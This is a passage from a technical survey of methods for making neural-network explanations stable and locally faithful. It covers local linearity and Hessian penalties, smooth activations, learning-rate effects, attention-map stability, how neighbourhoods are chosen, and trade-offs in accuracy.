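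A proof would remove this dependence on the attack. The main theorem in an earlier preprint on R2ET, *Provable Robust Saliency-based Explanations* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2022), gives an upper limit on the number of steps an attacker needs to reverse the order of two features or give up, but a defender needs a lower limit. The preprint's experiments are more persuasive. On COMPAS, thickness predicted how many steps an attack took much better than curvature did. According to the preprint, R2ET cannot maximise thickness directly and so does not always beat the alternatives.

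The computation needed to search for attacks is another reason for the interest in penalties that require less of it. In *Training for Stable Explanation for Free*, the version of R2ET presented at NeurIPS in 2024, Chen, Guo and colleagues add that adversarial training may lead to an arms race, since a network trained against one attack may be vulnerable to the next.

Recent work covers larger networks and other kinds of change in the input. *Consistent Evidence, Robust Recognition* (2026) trains vision transformers to keep their attributions consistent under geometric transformations such as a horizontal flip. On ImageNet-100, which has 100 classes of photographs, the stability score (higher is better) rose from 0.14 to 0.27 for a medium-sized transformer and from 0.15 to 0.23 for a larger one, while accuracy fell slightly. The attributions also became more compact, covering 31% of the image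 instead of 55% in the medium-sized model. The stability scores are not comparable with the overlaps above, because a flip moves every pixel and the explainer is different.

The earlier experiments did not cover attention maps, a popular way to explain transformers by how much attention the network gives each part of the input. Mehrpanah, Gamba and Azizpour (2026), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization*, compared several ways to reduce the input curvature that makes gradient maps fragile, and found that the gains often do not carry over to attention maps.

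## Penalising departure from the tangent, and other ways to reduce curvature

A saliency map shows the slopes of the tangent at one input, while LIME and ExpO-Fidelity fit a line to a whole neighbourhood. On the parabola $f(x) = x^2$, the tangent and the fitted line have the same slope, and their mean squared errors are $3\sigma^4$ and $2\sigma^4$ respectively. On a function with ripples, the two slopes can have opposite signs.

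The function $f(x) = x + 0.1\sin(20x)$ rises overall but has small ripples. At $x = 0.157$ it is on the falling side of a ripple, so the tangent has a slope of −1. With $\sigma = 0.5$ the ripples average out, and the fitted line has a slope of +1. Its mean squared error is 0.005, compared with 1.005 for the tangent. Even a flat line, with an error of 0.255, fits this neighbourhood better than the tangent does. With $\sigma = 0.01$, the fitted line has a slope of −0.96, close to that of the tangent.

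Plumb and colleagues plot a similar function whose tangents at 0.4 and 0.5 are very different, while a line fitted over the range from 0 to 1 follows the general trend. They therefore prefer fitted lines, and they expect penalties based on the model's gradient to have the same weakness as the tangent.

That is a good objection to using the tangent to explain a wide neighbourhood, but a weaker one to penalising the tangent's error in training. The fitted line has the smallest error of any line, so reducing the tangent's error over a neighbourhood also limits the fitted line's error. The reverse is not true, as the errors of 0.005 and 1.005 above show. A penalty on the tangent's error would therefore flatten the small ripples that ExpO-Fidelity hardly affects and that make saliency maps unstable.

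The tangent penalty also needs fewer neighbours than ExpO, which needs more neighbours than there are coefficients. The gradient at $x$ already determines the tangent, so a single neighbour can show a departure from it. However, training has to differentiate through the gradient, as it does with SENN's penalty.

### The local linearity regulariser

In *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*, Qin, Martens and colleagues (2019) penalised departure from the tangent to protect image classifiers against adversarial attacks, not to improve explanations. The usual protection is adversarial training, which searches for the worst nearby image. Each step of the search requires another backward pass, so there is an incentive to take only one or two.

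On CIFAR-10, networks that Qin and colleagues trained with a one- or two-step search had about 84% accuracy on clean images and 0% under a strong attack. With four steps, accuracy under attack was 46%, and 16 steps added almost nothing. The short searches had produced gradient obfuscation, a jagged loss surface on which a short search fails but a longer one succeeds.

If the loss were exactly linear around an image, the gradient would reveal the worst change in one step. Qin and colleagues therefore measure the largest departure of the loss $\ell$ from its tangent when each pixel may change by up to $\epsilon$:

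$$\Gamma(x) = \max_{\delta}\left|\ell(x+\delta) - \ell(x) - \delta^\top\nabla_x\ell(x)\right|$$

In the networks trained with one or two search steps, $\Gamma$ was around 10. With four or more steps it was around 0.1.

Their method, the local linearity regulariser, penalises $\Gamma$ directly:

1. Start from a random change $\delta$ within the permitted range.
2. Take a few gradient steps that increase the departure from the tangent, bringing $\delta$ back whenever it leaves the range.
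3. Hold the resulting $\delta^*$ fixed and take a gradient step on the network's parameters to reduce

$$\ell(x) + \lambda\,\Gamma(x) + \mu\left|\delta^{*\top}\nabla_x\ell(x)\right|$$

The last term is needed because a linear loss can still be steep. By the triangle inequality, the loss can change by at most $|\delta^\top\nabla_x\ell(x)| + \Gamma(x)$, so an attack has little effect if both are small. The networks use softplus activations because the penalty needs a smooth loss.

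The middle term also discourages steepness, even without the last one. Suppose that the model is a perfectly straight line, $f(x) = ax$, trained with the squared error $\tfrac{1}{2}(y - f(x))^2$. Moving by $\delta$ changes the prediction by $a\delta$, and the loss departs from its tangent by $\tfrac{1}{2}a^2\delta^2$. With $\delta = 0.5$, that is 0.125 for a slope of 1 and 1.125 for a slope of 3, although both models are exactly linear. The loss is a curved function of the model's output, so the only way to make it straight is to make the output change less. Qin and colleagues prove a general version. For the cross-entropy loss, which classifiers normally use,

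$$\left|\delta^\top\nabla_x\ell(x)\right| \le \sqrt{\frac{2}{p_y}\big(\Gamma(x) + e\big)}$$

where $p_y$ is the predicted probability of the correct class and $e$ is the error of a quadratic approximation to the loss.

Training a lending model for linearity of the loss would push the effect of income towards zero, even if a list of coefficients already described the model perfectly. A penalty meant to improve explanations would instead apply the same formula to the model's output, without the gradient term. The tangent's squared error would then be at most $\Gamma(x)^2$ throughout the neighbourhood.

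The table shows how well the method did at its intended task. Attack sizes are in pixel levels out of 255, and the ImageNet figures come from 1,000 test images.

| Dataset and attack size | Training method | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8 levels | Adversarial training | 85.1% | 48.8% |
| | Local linearity | 86.8% | 51.1% |
| ImageNet, 4 levels | Adversarial training | 69.2% | 39.7% |
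| | Local linearity | 72.7% | 47.0% |
| ImageNet, 16 levels | Adversarial training | 64.1% | 6.3% |
| | Local linearity | 51.2% | 6.1% |

For the smaller attack on ImageNet, training with the regulariser took 2 search steps and 7 hours, compared with 30 steps and 36 hours for adversarial training on the same number of chips. Removing the gradient term lowered accuracy under attack from 47.0% to 41.3% on ImageNet and from 51.1% to 49.4% on CIFAR-10. Against the 16-level attack, the regulariser lowered clean accuracy by 13 points with no benefit. Qin and colleagues think this attack is too large, since it adds visible parts of other objects to the picture.

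The benefit of linearity is clearest when the search takes only two steps. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training with two steps had 0% accuracy under attack, while the local linearity penalty alone, also with two steps, had 44.5%. *Stable and Efficient Adversarial Training through Local Linearization* (2022) later used the same departure from the tangent to stop networks from suddenly losing their robustness when trained with a search that takes little compute.

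Qin and colleagues did not measure explanations. Their networks probably have steadier gradient maps, given how much adversarial training helped in most of the experiments on Robust Attribution Regularization and ART, but the accuracy figures don't show whether they do.

### How curvature limits the movement of a gradient map

In *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019) showed that a barely visible change to an image can make its explanation map closely resemble that of another image. They took pairs of ImageNet photographs, computed the map of one, and searched for a change to the other that would reproduce this map without changing the network's output. In one example, a photograph of a dog received the map of a cat. They tested 100 images for each of six explanation methods. The maps closely resembled their targets, the predicted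 class never changed, and the median change in the network's output was about 0.001.

They explain this geometrically. The altered image has nearly the same output as the original, so both lie on the same contour of the function. The gradient is perpendicular to the contour, just as the steepest way up a hill is perpendicular to the contour lines on a map, so the gradient can turn sharply over a short distance only if the contour bends sharply.

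Dombrowski, Anders and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Robust Explanations for Deep Neural Networks*, give a simpler version of the argument. The Hessian $H$ is the rate at which the gradient changes, so adding it up along a path from $x$ to $x'$ gives the total change. If the size of $H$ never exceeds $H_{\max}$ and the path has length $L$, then

$$\lVert\nabla f(x) - \nabla f(x')\rVert \le H_{\max}\,L$$

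For the parabola, the second derivative is 2, so a move of 0.1 changes the slope by exactly 0.2. For the ripple $0.1\sin(20x)$, the second derivative reaches 40, so the upper bound on the change in slope for the same move is 4, and the actual change can be as large as 3.4.

This bound has the scale problem from the previous section, because shrinking a model's scores also shrinks its curvature. *Efficiently Training Low-Curvature Neural Networks* (2022) avoids it by dividing the curvature by the size of the gradient to get a normalised curvature. This ratio limits the relative change in the gradient, so shrinking the scores no longer helps.

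### Smoother activations and a penalty on the Hessian

In a ReLU network, the gradient stays constant within each linear piece and jumps at the kinks between pieces. The softplus replaces each kink with a bend:

$$\text{softplus}_\beta(z) = \frac{1}{\beta}\ln\left(1 + e^{\beta z}\right)$$

The softplus's second derivative is at most $\beta/4$, which is 2.5 at $\beta = 10$ and 0.25 at $\beta = 1$. As $\beta$ grows, the softplus approaches the ReLU. Dombrowski and colleagues proved in 2019 that the change in the gradient's direction has an upper limit proportional to $\beta$, provided the gradient does not become too small.

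Dombrowski and colleagues first used softplus smoothing without retraining the network. The original ReLU network still makes the prediction, and a softplus copy with $\beta$ around 1 produces only the explanation map. This largely recovered the original maps of manipulated images. An attacker who knows about the smoothing can target the smoothed map instead, but they found it much harder to manipulate.

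For a one-layer network, they also proved that the smoothed gradient equals the average of the ordinary gradient over random neighbours. SmoothGrad, an older method, estimates such an average from 10 to 50 noisy copies of the image, while the softplus needs only one pass. Agarwal and colleagues showed that, for normally distributed neighbours, this average is also the slope of LIME's fitted line. Smoothing the activations therefore moves the explanation from the tangent towards the line fitted over a neighbourhood. However, the map describes the softened copy, not the network that made the prediction.

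In their 2020 paper, Dombrowski and colleagues changed the network itself by training with softplus activations, adding weight decay (a penalty on large weights), and penalising the sum of the Hessian's squared entries, $\lVert H\rVert_F^2$. Computing this sum exactly takes one backward pass for each input feature, or 3,072 for a CIFAR-10 image. For this reason, Chen and colleagues used the exact penalty only on the three tabular datasets in their R2ET preprint.

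A random vector makes the penalty affordable. If the entries of $v$ are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, then

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\lVert Hv\rVert^2\right] = \lVert H\rVert_F^2$$

and software can compute $Hv$ with two backward passes, however many features there are. For the product $f(x) = x_1x_2$, the vector $Hv$ is $(v_2, v_1)$, so its squared length is $v_1^2 + v_2^2$, with an average of 2. That equals the sum of the squared entries of $H$. The estimate therefore includes the interaction between the two features, which ExpO-1D-Fidelity misses.

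If the Hessian is constant over the neighbourhood, this penalty and the full version of ExpO-Fidelity differ only by a constant factor. For a less regular function they can differ a lot, because the Hessian at $x$ doesn't describe the function further away. Like ART, the Hessian penalty needs a smooth activation in place of the ReLU.

Dombrowski and colleagues tested these changes with convolutional networks on CIFAR-10. They added random noise with a standard deviation of 2.5% of the pixel range and measured the correlation between the maps before and after. With all three changes, the average correlation rose from 0.32 to 0.73 for gradient maps and from 0.53 to 0.82 for integrated gradients. Layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes scores backwards through the network by its own rules, started higher, at 0.91, and rose to 0.98.

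Each change helped on its own but reduced accuracy if taken too far. The Hessian penalty hardly changed the size of the weights, so it was not just weight decay in another form. The bound covers the worst case, but these results are for random noise, so they don't show how well the networks would withstand the attack from the 2019 paper.

### Larger learning rates

All of these methods alter the loss or the network. Mehrpanah and colleagues argue that a large learning rate in ordinary stochastic gradient descent has a similar effect without extra computation. The learning rate $\eta$ sets the size of each parameter update.

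The argument begins with the curvature of the loss as the parameters change. For a single parameter $\theta$ with loss $\tfrac{1}{2}h\theta^2$, the curvature is $h$, and each training step with learning rate $\eta$ multiplies $\theta$ by $1 - \eta h$. This brings $\theta$ closer to the minimum only if $h$ is below $2/\eta$, a limit researchers call the edge of stability. Training can therefore settle in a valley with a curvature of up to 400 when $\eta = 0.005$, but only up to 4 when $\eta = 0.5$. For a full network, the corresponding result limits the sum of the curvatures over all the parameters.

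The next step connects parameters with inputs. A network's first layer multiplies inputs by weights, so a small change in an input has much the same effect as a small change in a weight. For a single unit $f = a(wx)$, the slope with respect to $x$ is $w/x$ times the slope with respect to $w$. For a deeper network, Mehrpanah and colleagues use an existing inequality with a factor $c$ that depends on the size of the signals and weights in each layer. Combining the two results gives

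$$\text{input curvature} \;\lesssim\; \frac{1}{c}\cdot\frac{2}{\eta}$$

so a larger $\eta$ lowers the limit.

The formal result requires a constant learning rate, a twice-differentiable loss, and training that has nearly converged to a stable solution. It also requires that $c$ does not fall as the learning rate rises. Mehrpanah and colleagues checked this last assumption on a three-layer network for handwritten digits and found that $c$ rose with the learning rate. On the same network, the maps became steadier well before convergence. They present the result as a trend that holds on average and may fail early in training or with optimisers that adapt the step size for each parameter.

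But a lower limit on curvature doesn't guarantee lower curvature. With $c = 1$ and learning rates of 0.005 and 0.5, the limits are 400 and 4. Curvatures of 1 and 3, respectively, would fall within these limits, even though the larger rate produced the higher curvature. Mehrpanah and colleagues add that the gap between limit and value shrinks as the rate rises, but it also shrinks in this example, from 399 to 1. The proposition is therefore best read as a reason to test experimentally whether a higher rate lowers curvature.

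### The comparison on Imagenette

Mehrpanah and colleagues trained a convolutional network (ResNet-50) and a vision transformer (ViT-B/16) from scratch on Imagenette, a set of photographs in ten ImageNet classes. They stopped each run once the training loss reached a set threshold, so they could compare models that fitted the data about equally well.

For each of 500 images, they searched for the nearby image whose gradient map was at the largest angle to the original's. Their sensitivity score is $2\sin(\alpha/2)$, where $\alpha$ is the angle between the two maps, minus a very small penalty for changing the output. The score is 0 for maps that point the same way and 2 for opposite ones, and shrinking the gradients does not affect it.

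| Training method | ResNet-50 accuracy | ResNet-50 sensitivity | ViT accuracy | ViT sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty, small learning rate | 77% | 0.61 | 67% | 0.11 |
| Explicit "curvature" penalty | 84% | 0.11 | 74% | 0.08 |
| Adversarial training | 78% | 0.21 | 68% | 0.08 |
| Sharpness-aware minimisation | 79% | 0.30 | 66% | 0.10 |
| Smooth activations from the start | 75% | 0.10 | 63% | 0.07 |
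| Activations smoothed after training | 10% | 0.00 | 59% | 0.06 |
| No penalty, large learning rate | 83% | 0.10 | 73% | 0.07 |

For ResNet-50, the large learning rate reduced the score from 0.61 to 0.10, which means the angle fell from about 36 degrees to 6. The explicit penalty did about equally well and had slightly higher accuracy, but made training about four times slower. Sharpness-aware minimisation, which looks for parameters where the loss stays low under small changes to them, helped less.

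Smoothing the activations after training gave a perfect 0.00 only because it reduced the network's accuracy to 10%, which is no better than guessing among ten classes. This result doesn't count against the 2019 proposal by Dombrowski and colleagues, which uses the original network for predictions and the smoothed copy only for the explanation map.

Despite its name, the explicit curvature penalty acts on the size of the gradient. It is

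$$\lambda\,\lVert\nabla_x \log p_y(x)\rVert^2$$

which contains no second derivatives of the model. The name makes more sense for the loss than for the model. With squared error, the loss of a straight line $f(x) = ax$ has a curvature of $a^2$, the square of the model's slope, and the theory behind the large learning rate uses the same approximation. But a straight line has perfectly stable gradients at any slope. The comparison therefore pits a large learning rate against a penalty on steepness, and it leaves open how either would compare with the Hessian penalty from the 2020 paper.

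The improvement may also look larger than most users would see, because the baseline's learning rate was 0.005, a hundredth of the large one. Mehrpanah and colleagues kept it low because several of the other methods diverged at higher rates. The large rate raised ResNet-50's accuracy by six points, so anyone tuning for accuracy would probably have moved towards it anyway. The transformer's baseline maps were already fairly steady. A single large rate made its training unstable, so the researchers used 0.1 for most of the network and 0.01 for the final classifier.

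The results on CIFAR-10 are less favourable. With a smaller ResNet, the explicit penalty raised the sensitivity of gradient maps from 0.35 to 0.57. The large learning rate lowered it to 0.24, but adversarial training lowered it to 0.18 and training with smooth activations to 0.08. For integrated gradients, the large learning rate raised sensitivity slightly, from 0.11 to 0.14. A large learning rate is easy to try, but it is not a dependable substitute for the other methods.

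### Why the gains did not carry over to attention maps

A vision transformer divides an image into patches. In each attention layer, every patch has a set of weights that determine how much information it takes from each of the others. The softmax function makes these weights positive and scales them to sum to one. An attention map displays these weights, so its stability does not depend directly on the curvature of the model's output.

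Mehrpanah and colleagues relate the stability of an attention map to its entropy, which is highest when a layer spreads its weights evenly. With two patches, weights that must stay between 0.4 and 0.6 can move at most from (0.6, 0.4) to (0.4, 0.6), a distance of 0.28. Weights that can take any value between 0 and 1 can move from (1, 0) to (0, 1), a distance of 1.41. A lower minimum entropy therefore lets an attack move the weights further. Large learning rates tend to enlarge the parameters that produce the weights, which lowers the minimum entropy. So a large learning rate can make an attention map less stable even though it steadies a gradient map.

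This argument only bounds how far the weights could move, but the results on Imagenette mostly agree with it. With the large learning rate, the sensitivity of the last layer's map stayed at 0.14, while that of attention rollout, which combines the maps of all the layers, rose from 0.12 to 0.35. The explicit penalty raised rollout's sensitivity to 0.30. Adversarial training reduced both scores slightly, but the resulting maps are of little use because they highlight every patch almost equally.

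Mehrpanah and colleagues tested whether the softmax was responsible by replacing it with kernelised attention, which does not force the attention weights to add up to one. The large learning rate then reduced sensitivity from 0.47 to 0.33 for the last layer and from 0.29 to 0.17 for rollout, but raised it from 0.73 to 1.01 for a method that combines attention with gradients. Even after the reduction, the last-layer maps were more than twice as sensitive as those of the ordinary softmax transformer.

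The improvement appeared with only one of the activation functions they tried, GELU, and they cannot yet explain why closely related functions behave differently. They offer kernelised attention as a test of the theory, not a finished remedy. Models that use it cannot reuse the weights of existing pretrained transformers. They have not yet tried any of this on the full ImageNet dataset.

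## How the choice of neighbourhood decides what is enforced

A neighbourhood penalty constrains a model only at the points it samples. The prediction loss also fits the model to the labels at real records, but away from those records the penalty may be the only part of the training loss that acts on the output. The choice of neighbours therefore largely determines how the model behaves there.

| Neighbours | Used by | Effect where there are no data |
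|---|---|---|
| Normal noise on every feature | ExpO-Fidelity | Model becomes more linear in all directions, including towards combinations that never occur |
| Noise on one feature at a time | ExpO-1D-Fidelity | Model becomes more linear along each feature, but interactions are unrestricted |
| Nearby time steps | Witnesses for time series | No direct effect |
| Similar molecules from the dataset | Witnesses for molecules | No direct effect |
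| Points between two real records | Local Fidelity Regularization | Model becomes more linear between records of the same class |
| Worst point in a small ball | Local linearity regulariser | Loss stays near its tangent in every direction, up to a fixed distance |

Lee and colleagues point out that the points in a time window can have very different values, so they need not lie in a small ball. If a window spans a sudden shock, training pushes the model towards one line across the whole jump. For molecules, they used matched molecular pair analysis, which automatically searches for molecules that differ by a small chemical edit, so every neighbour is a real compound.

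Interpolation stays within the range of the data, but a point between two records can still be unlike either. Mixup, an older training method, has this problem. It averages two inputs and their labels in the same proportions, then trains on the result. Suppose that applicants with a feature value of 0 or 2 default, while those with a value of 1 repay. Mixing an applicant at 0 equally with one at 2 produces an applicant at 1 who is labelled as defaulting, which contradicts the real data. *MixUp as Locally Linear Out-Of-Manifold Regularization* (2018) calls this manifold intrusion and notes that no model can then satisfy both the data and the mixup constraint. *Preventing Manifold Intrusion with Locality* (2022) reduces the risk by mixing only records that are close together.

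Local Fidelity Regularization interpolates between records of the same class, but it does not average their labels. The two outer applicants in this example are in the same class, so if the method counts them as neighbours, its penalty will push the model to flatten the real difference between them.

### Training, scoring and explaining

A fidelity score can involve separate neighbourhoods for training, for scoring and inside the explainer. Plumb and colleagues trained with $\sigma = 0.5$ and scored with $\sigma = 0.1$, on features with a variance of one, and left LIME at its default settings. When they compared several widths on the housing data, training at 0.5 generally gave slightly better scores than the other widths, and LIME's error rose slowly as the scoring neighbourhood widened.

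A training neighbourhood five times wider than the scoring one works best, probably because LIME's own neighbourhood is wider still. According to the documentation of MindSpore, a machine-learning framework that includes a copy of LIME, LIME samples a numerical feature from a normal distribution with the mean and standard deviation of the training data. The samples therefore centre on the average record rather than on the input. LIME then gives more weight to the samples near the input.

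The parabola $f(x) = x^2$ shows the effect of fitting an explanation at one neighbourhood width and scoring it at another. A line fitted around $x$ with $\sigma = 1$ has the right slope but lies 1 above the curve at $x$. Its mean squared error at $\sigma = 0.1$ is 0.98, compared with 0.0002 for a line fitted at that width. Nearly all of the 0.98 comes from the gap at $x$.

The results from Plumb and colleagues follow the same pattern. For ordinary networks, LIME's point fidelity and neighbourhood fidelity were nearly equal, at 0.110 and 0.112 on the music data and 0.116 and 0.117 on MSD. LIME's scores therefore mostly measure how far its line is from the model's output at the input, which depends on how the model curves across LIME's wide neighbourhood. They barely reflect errors in the slopes, since at $\sigma = 0.1$ an error of 1 in one coefficient adds only 0.01 to the mean squared error.

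No single $\sigma$ can match the neighbourhoods MAPLE learns, but the penalty still improved MAPLE's explanations. Besides halving on the housing data, MAPLE's neighbourhood error with the full penalty fell by 92% on autompgs, 78% on winequality-red, 23% on communities and 22% on music. The explanation's slope affects some of these scores more than others. On communities, MAPLE's point fidelity was 0.16 and its neighbourhood fidelity was 0.31, so about half of the error appeared only away from the input.

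The communities and music datasets have 102 and 69 features but fewer than 2,000 records each. MSD has 90 features and over half a million records. LIME's error fell by 75% on MSD, compared with 28% on communities and 41% on music. Seven datasets are too few to establish a cause, but the pattern fits the work of Li and colleagues, whose bound on the error at new inputs is tighter when neighbourhoods overlap more.

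ExpO uses one neighbourhood width, $\sigma$, for the whole dataset, which may be too wide for some inputs and too narrow for others. Gaudel and colleagues developed S-LIME, a variant of LIME that samples neighbours at the chosen width instead of reweighting a fixed set. For a deep network that classified time series, the best widths for three inputs were 0.0001, 0.003 and 0.02. For logistic regression, the same width was best for every input.

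Other explainers use points far outside all these neighbourhoods. Han and colleagues show that integrated gradients fit a linear function to the model along the entire path from a baseline of zero to the input $x$. A penalty on small perturbations of $x$ constrains the model only near the end of that path, unless other training records lie near the rest of it.

### Errors near the centre

Burger tested explainers rather than training penalties, but the results also matter for ExpO because it computes its penalty on the same kind of random neighbours.

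In the two-dimensional experiment from the first section, the surrogates were least accurate near the point they explained. Burger picked 50 points where a network was undecided between two classes, drew neighbours around each with a standard deviation of 1, and fitted a logistic surrogate at each point. Compared with a constant prediction, the surrogates removed an average of 74% of the error overall but only 26% within 0.3 of the point.

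This inner region held 4.3% of the neighbours and had a mean squared error of 0.1094, so it contributed $0.043 \times 0.1094 = 0.0047$ to the overall error of 0.0536, or about 9%. If a training penalty used these samples, removing all of the inner error would reduce the penalty by about 9%, as would removing about one seventh of the error beyond a distance of 0.7. The penalty would therefore mostly straighten the model at some distance from the input.

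This imbalance grows quickly with the number of features. For the housing data, which has 11 features, a typical scoring neighbour lies 0.33 from the input and a typical training neighbour lies 1.66 from it. Fewer than one training neighbour in a million comes as close as a typical scoring neighbour, so in principle training could leave the model's behaviour in that inner region almost unconstrained.

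ExpO still improved the scores at $\sigma = 0.1$, so the networks evidently did not behave this way. They tend to be fairly smooth, and the area close to one record also lies in the neighbourhoods of others. Both factors help less when the data are sparse.

### Impossible and unlikely neighbours

Burger also generated neighbours for people in the Adult census data using five numerical features. With independent normal noise, 72.9% of the neighbours broke a physical constraint. With noise that preserved the correlations between features, 73.2% did. Most violations were negative capital gains or losses. If a person has zero for both, normal noise makes each one negative half the time, so at least one is negative in 75% of cases. Reducing $\sigma$ would not change this.

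The figure depends heavily on those two columns. On six Adult features that did not include them, LIME's own sampler broke a physical constraint in only 0.2% of cases. Drawing neighbours from the 150 nearest training records produced no violations in the five-feature test.

The effect of impossible neighbours on a training penalty is less obvious. Let $f(x) = \max(0, x)$ be the effect of capital gains on a score, and consider a person with no gains. Their gains can only increase, so the slope is 1 for every possible change. But a line fitted to neighbours drawn with normal noise of variance $\sigma^2$ also covers the flat part below zero, so its slope is 0.5 and its mean squared error is about $0.09\sigma^2$. The penalty pushes the model to continue the upward slope into negative gains, which makes the fitted slope 1, the correct value. This need not reduce accuracy, because no real person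 has negative gains.

Impossible neighbours can therefore do some good. But in this example the fidelity error drops to zero even though the model was already exactly linear for every possible person, so some of the improvement in a published score could come from impossible neighbours. They also use up computation, because about three quarters of the neighbours in the Adult test would check only predictions that the model could never have to make.

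Other neighbours are possible but very unusual, especially when features are correlated. For two features with a correlation of 0.95, Burger defined unusual points as those in the sparsest 10% of the distribution. Independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.5, the width ExpO uses in training, made 38% of neighbours unusual, compared with 1.2% for noise with the same correlation as the data. For a weakly correlated pair of features in a breast cancer dataset, the two kinds of noise gave nearly the same result.

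Realistic neighbours have a disadvantage, though. Suppose that income and savings usually rise together, and that a model computes

$$f(x) = x_1 + x_2 + 5(x_1 - x_2)^2$$

The squared term hardly changes when both features move together. With independent noise, the fidelity penalty is $200\sigma^4$. A noise correlation of 0.95 reduces it by a factor of 400, to $0.5\sigma^4$. The model can then remain strongly curved in the direction an applicant moves by raising income without changing savings. Correlated noise is better for explaining how the model treats typical records, while independent noise is better for predicting the effect of changing one feature.

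### When sampling changes the coefficients

In Burger's census experiment, described in the first section, shuffling the neighbours' columns often changed LIME's top-ranked feature but hardly affected the fit. The unshuffled neighbours were real records near the input, and drawing a second sample of them changed the top feature in 8% of cases. Using LIME's own sampler instead changed it in 90% of cases and also worsened the fit, raising the mean squared error from 0.0064 to 0.0172.

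A low fidelity penalty doesn't guarantee that different explainers will report the same coefficients. If the model were exactly linear over all the neighbours, any set of them that varied in enough directions would give the same coefficients. In practice, some curvature and interactions remain, and each sampler can divide their effect among the coefficients differently. Plumb and colleagues measured LIME and MAPLE separately, but did not report whether training with the penalty made the two agree more closely. Testing this would be useful because agreement between explainers depends less on any one choice of neighbourhood.

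### Categories and many features

Random noise does not suit categorical features. If a dataset codes marital status as a separate 0-or-1 column for each option, adding noise can produce someone who is 0.7 married and 0.2 divorced. LIME instead draws a category according to its frequency in the training data, then records only whether it matches the original. In the MindSpore documentation's example, this gives one coefficient for having the person's present occupation rather than any other, which can't be used to compare two particular alternatives.

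For yes-or-no features, *Probabilistic Linear Explanations* (2026) uses a neighbourhood in which a record's probability falls exponentially with the number of features that differ from the original. This is the same as flipping each feature independently with the same probability. Even a modest flipping probability can produce neighbours that differ from the original in several features. With 50 features and a 10% chance of flipping each one, a neighbour differs in five features on average, and only 0.5% of neighbours are identical to the original.

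When only a yes-or-no feature varies, a straight line always fits the model's output exactly, because the feature has only two values. If every neighbour is valid, ExpO-1D-Fidelity therefore has no effect on these features, and the full version can penalise only their interactions with other features. With normal noise, the one-dimensional penalty does have an effect, but it acts at values such as 0.4, which no record can have.

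Hammer and colleagues interpolate between records because, with many features, real neighbours are often too far away to be useful. But if there are fewer records than features, the lines between records cannot cover every direction. If a dataset has 500 records and 1,636 features, the records define at most 499 independent directions, however many points the method places between them. The penalty would then have no direct effect on the model in at least 1,137 directions. Random noise covers every direction, but a full linear fit then needs more neighbours than it has coefficients.

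*ITL-LIME* (2025) deals with scarce data by combining the input's own neighbours with real records from a related dataset. This makes LIME's explanations more stable and faithful, but using the same approach in a penalty would require a suitable second dataset.

### Images and text

ExpO-Stability adds a little noise to each pixel, which produces speckled digits but not digits with thicker strokes or different shapes. LIME instead hides whole patches, which is a larger change and easier to interpret, but can make the image look unnatural. S-LIME fades patches towards black by a variable amount. For one network on CIFAR-10, Gaudel and colleagues found an average $R^2$ of 0.84 with S-LIME and 0.55 with LIME. For another on MNIST, the averages were about equal, at 0.56 with S-LIME and 0.57 with LIME. Because the fading is continuous, a training penalty could use it at any chosen width.

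A word cannot fade in this way, and Gaudel and colleagues say that S-LIME cannot be defined for text. LIME deletes words, so "The movie was bad" may become "movie bad", which is unlike the text the classifier saw in training. In *LIME-LLM* (2026), a language model writes fluent alternatives that change selected words. LIME-LLM is an explanation method, and generating new sentences at every training step would be slow. A training penalty could use sentences generated once in advance, but the language model's output would then determine where the classifier becomes more linear.

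Neighbours can also be defined in a network's internal representation (an embedding) or in terms of concepts such as fur and ears. Small changes there may be more meaningful than pixel noise, but a learned space does not guarantee sensible neighbours. *Mixup Regularization* (2025) warns that manifold intrusion can also occur when mixup interpolates between learned features. The gradient penalty in Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola's self-explaining networks can use concepts, but it does not sample neighbours in concept space.

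*FACE* (Bhusal, Rampazzi and colleagues, 2025) keeps the image classifier fixed and adjusts the concepts used to explain it. The method approximates the classifier's internal activations as combinations of a few concepts. To find concepts that preserve the classifier's decisions, it penalises any difference between the predictions from the original and approximate activations. On the ImageNet and COCO classes tested, the approximations kept every originally correct prediction, while an older method kept only 40% of them for the class "train".

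They also argue that this penalty makes the classifier locally linear in the concepts. The argument is weak because the penalty compares predictions for the original activations with predictions for their approximation, and doesn't measure what happens when a concept changes. If the approximation were perfect, the penalty would be zero for any classifier, however nonlinear.

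## What the objectives trade away and what their measures miss

Lee and colleagues point out that strict local linearity implies global linearity. Suppose a model with one feature is exactly linear within each of two overlapping neighbourhoods. Both lines must match the model's output in the overlap, and two lines that agree at two different points are the same line. A third neighbourhood that overlaps the second must also follow this line, and so on across the data. With $d$ features the argument is the same, except that each overlap must contain $d + 1$ points that together determine a linear function.

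ExpO draws its random neighbours from a normal distribution, which makes this even stricter. The distribution reaches every possible input, although with tiny probability far away, so a continuous model can have an expected penalty of zero at even one input only if it is linear everywhere. With bounded neighbourhoods, a model can have zero penalty and still use a different linear function for each of two well-separated groups of loan applicants. Without such gaps, driving the penalty to zero would leave an ordinary linear model, so a useful penalty has to leave some error.

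### The price in accuracy

Suppose that the true relationship is $y = x^2$, that $x$ is normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1, and that the model can be any function $ax^2 + bx + c$. The fidelity penalty is $2a^2\sigma^4$ at every input, whatever $b$ and $c$ are. The best $b$ is 0, and the best $c$ is $1 - a$, which corrects the average prediction. What remains of the prediction error is $(1-a)^2$ times the variance of $x^2$, which is 2. Training therefore minimises

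$$2(1-a)^2 + \gamma \cdot 2a^2\sigma^4$$

and setting the derivative to zero gives

$$a = \frac{1}{1 + \gamma\sigma^4}$$

| Neighbourhood width σ | Penalty weight γ | Curvature a | Prediction error | Fidelity error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.125 |
| 0.5 | 1.6 | 0.91 | 0.017 | 0.103 |
| 0.5 | 16 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.031 |
| 0.5 | 160 | 0.09 | 1.65 | 0.001 |
| 0.1 | 16 | 0.998 | 0.000005 | 0.0002 |

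With a light penalty ($\gamma = 1.6$), the fidelity error falls by 17% and the prediction error is less than 1% of the variance in the data. With a heavier penalty ($\gamma = 16$), the fidelity error falls by 75%, but the prediction error reaches a quarter of the variance.

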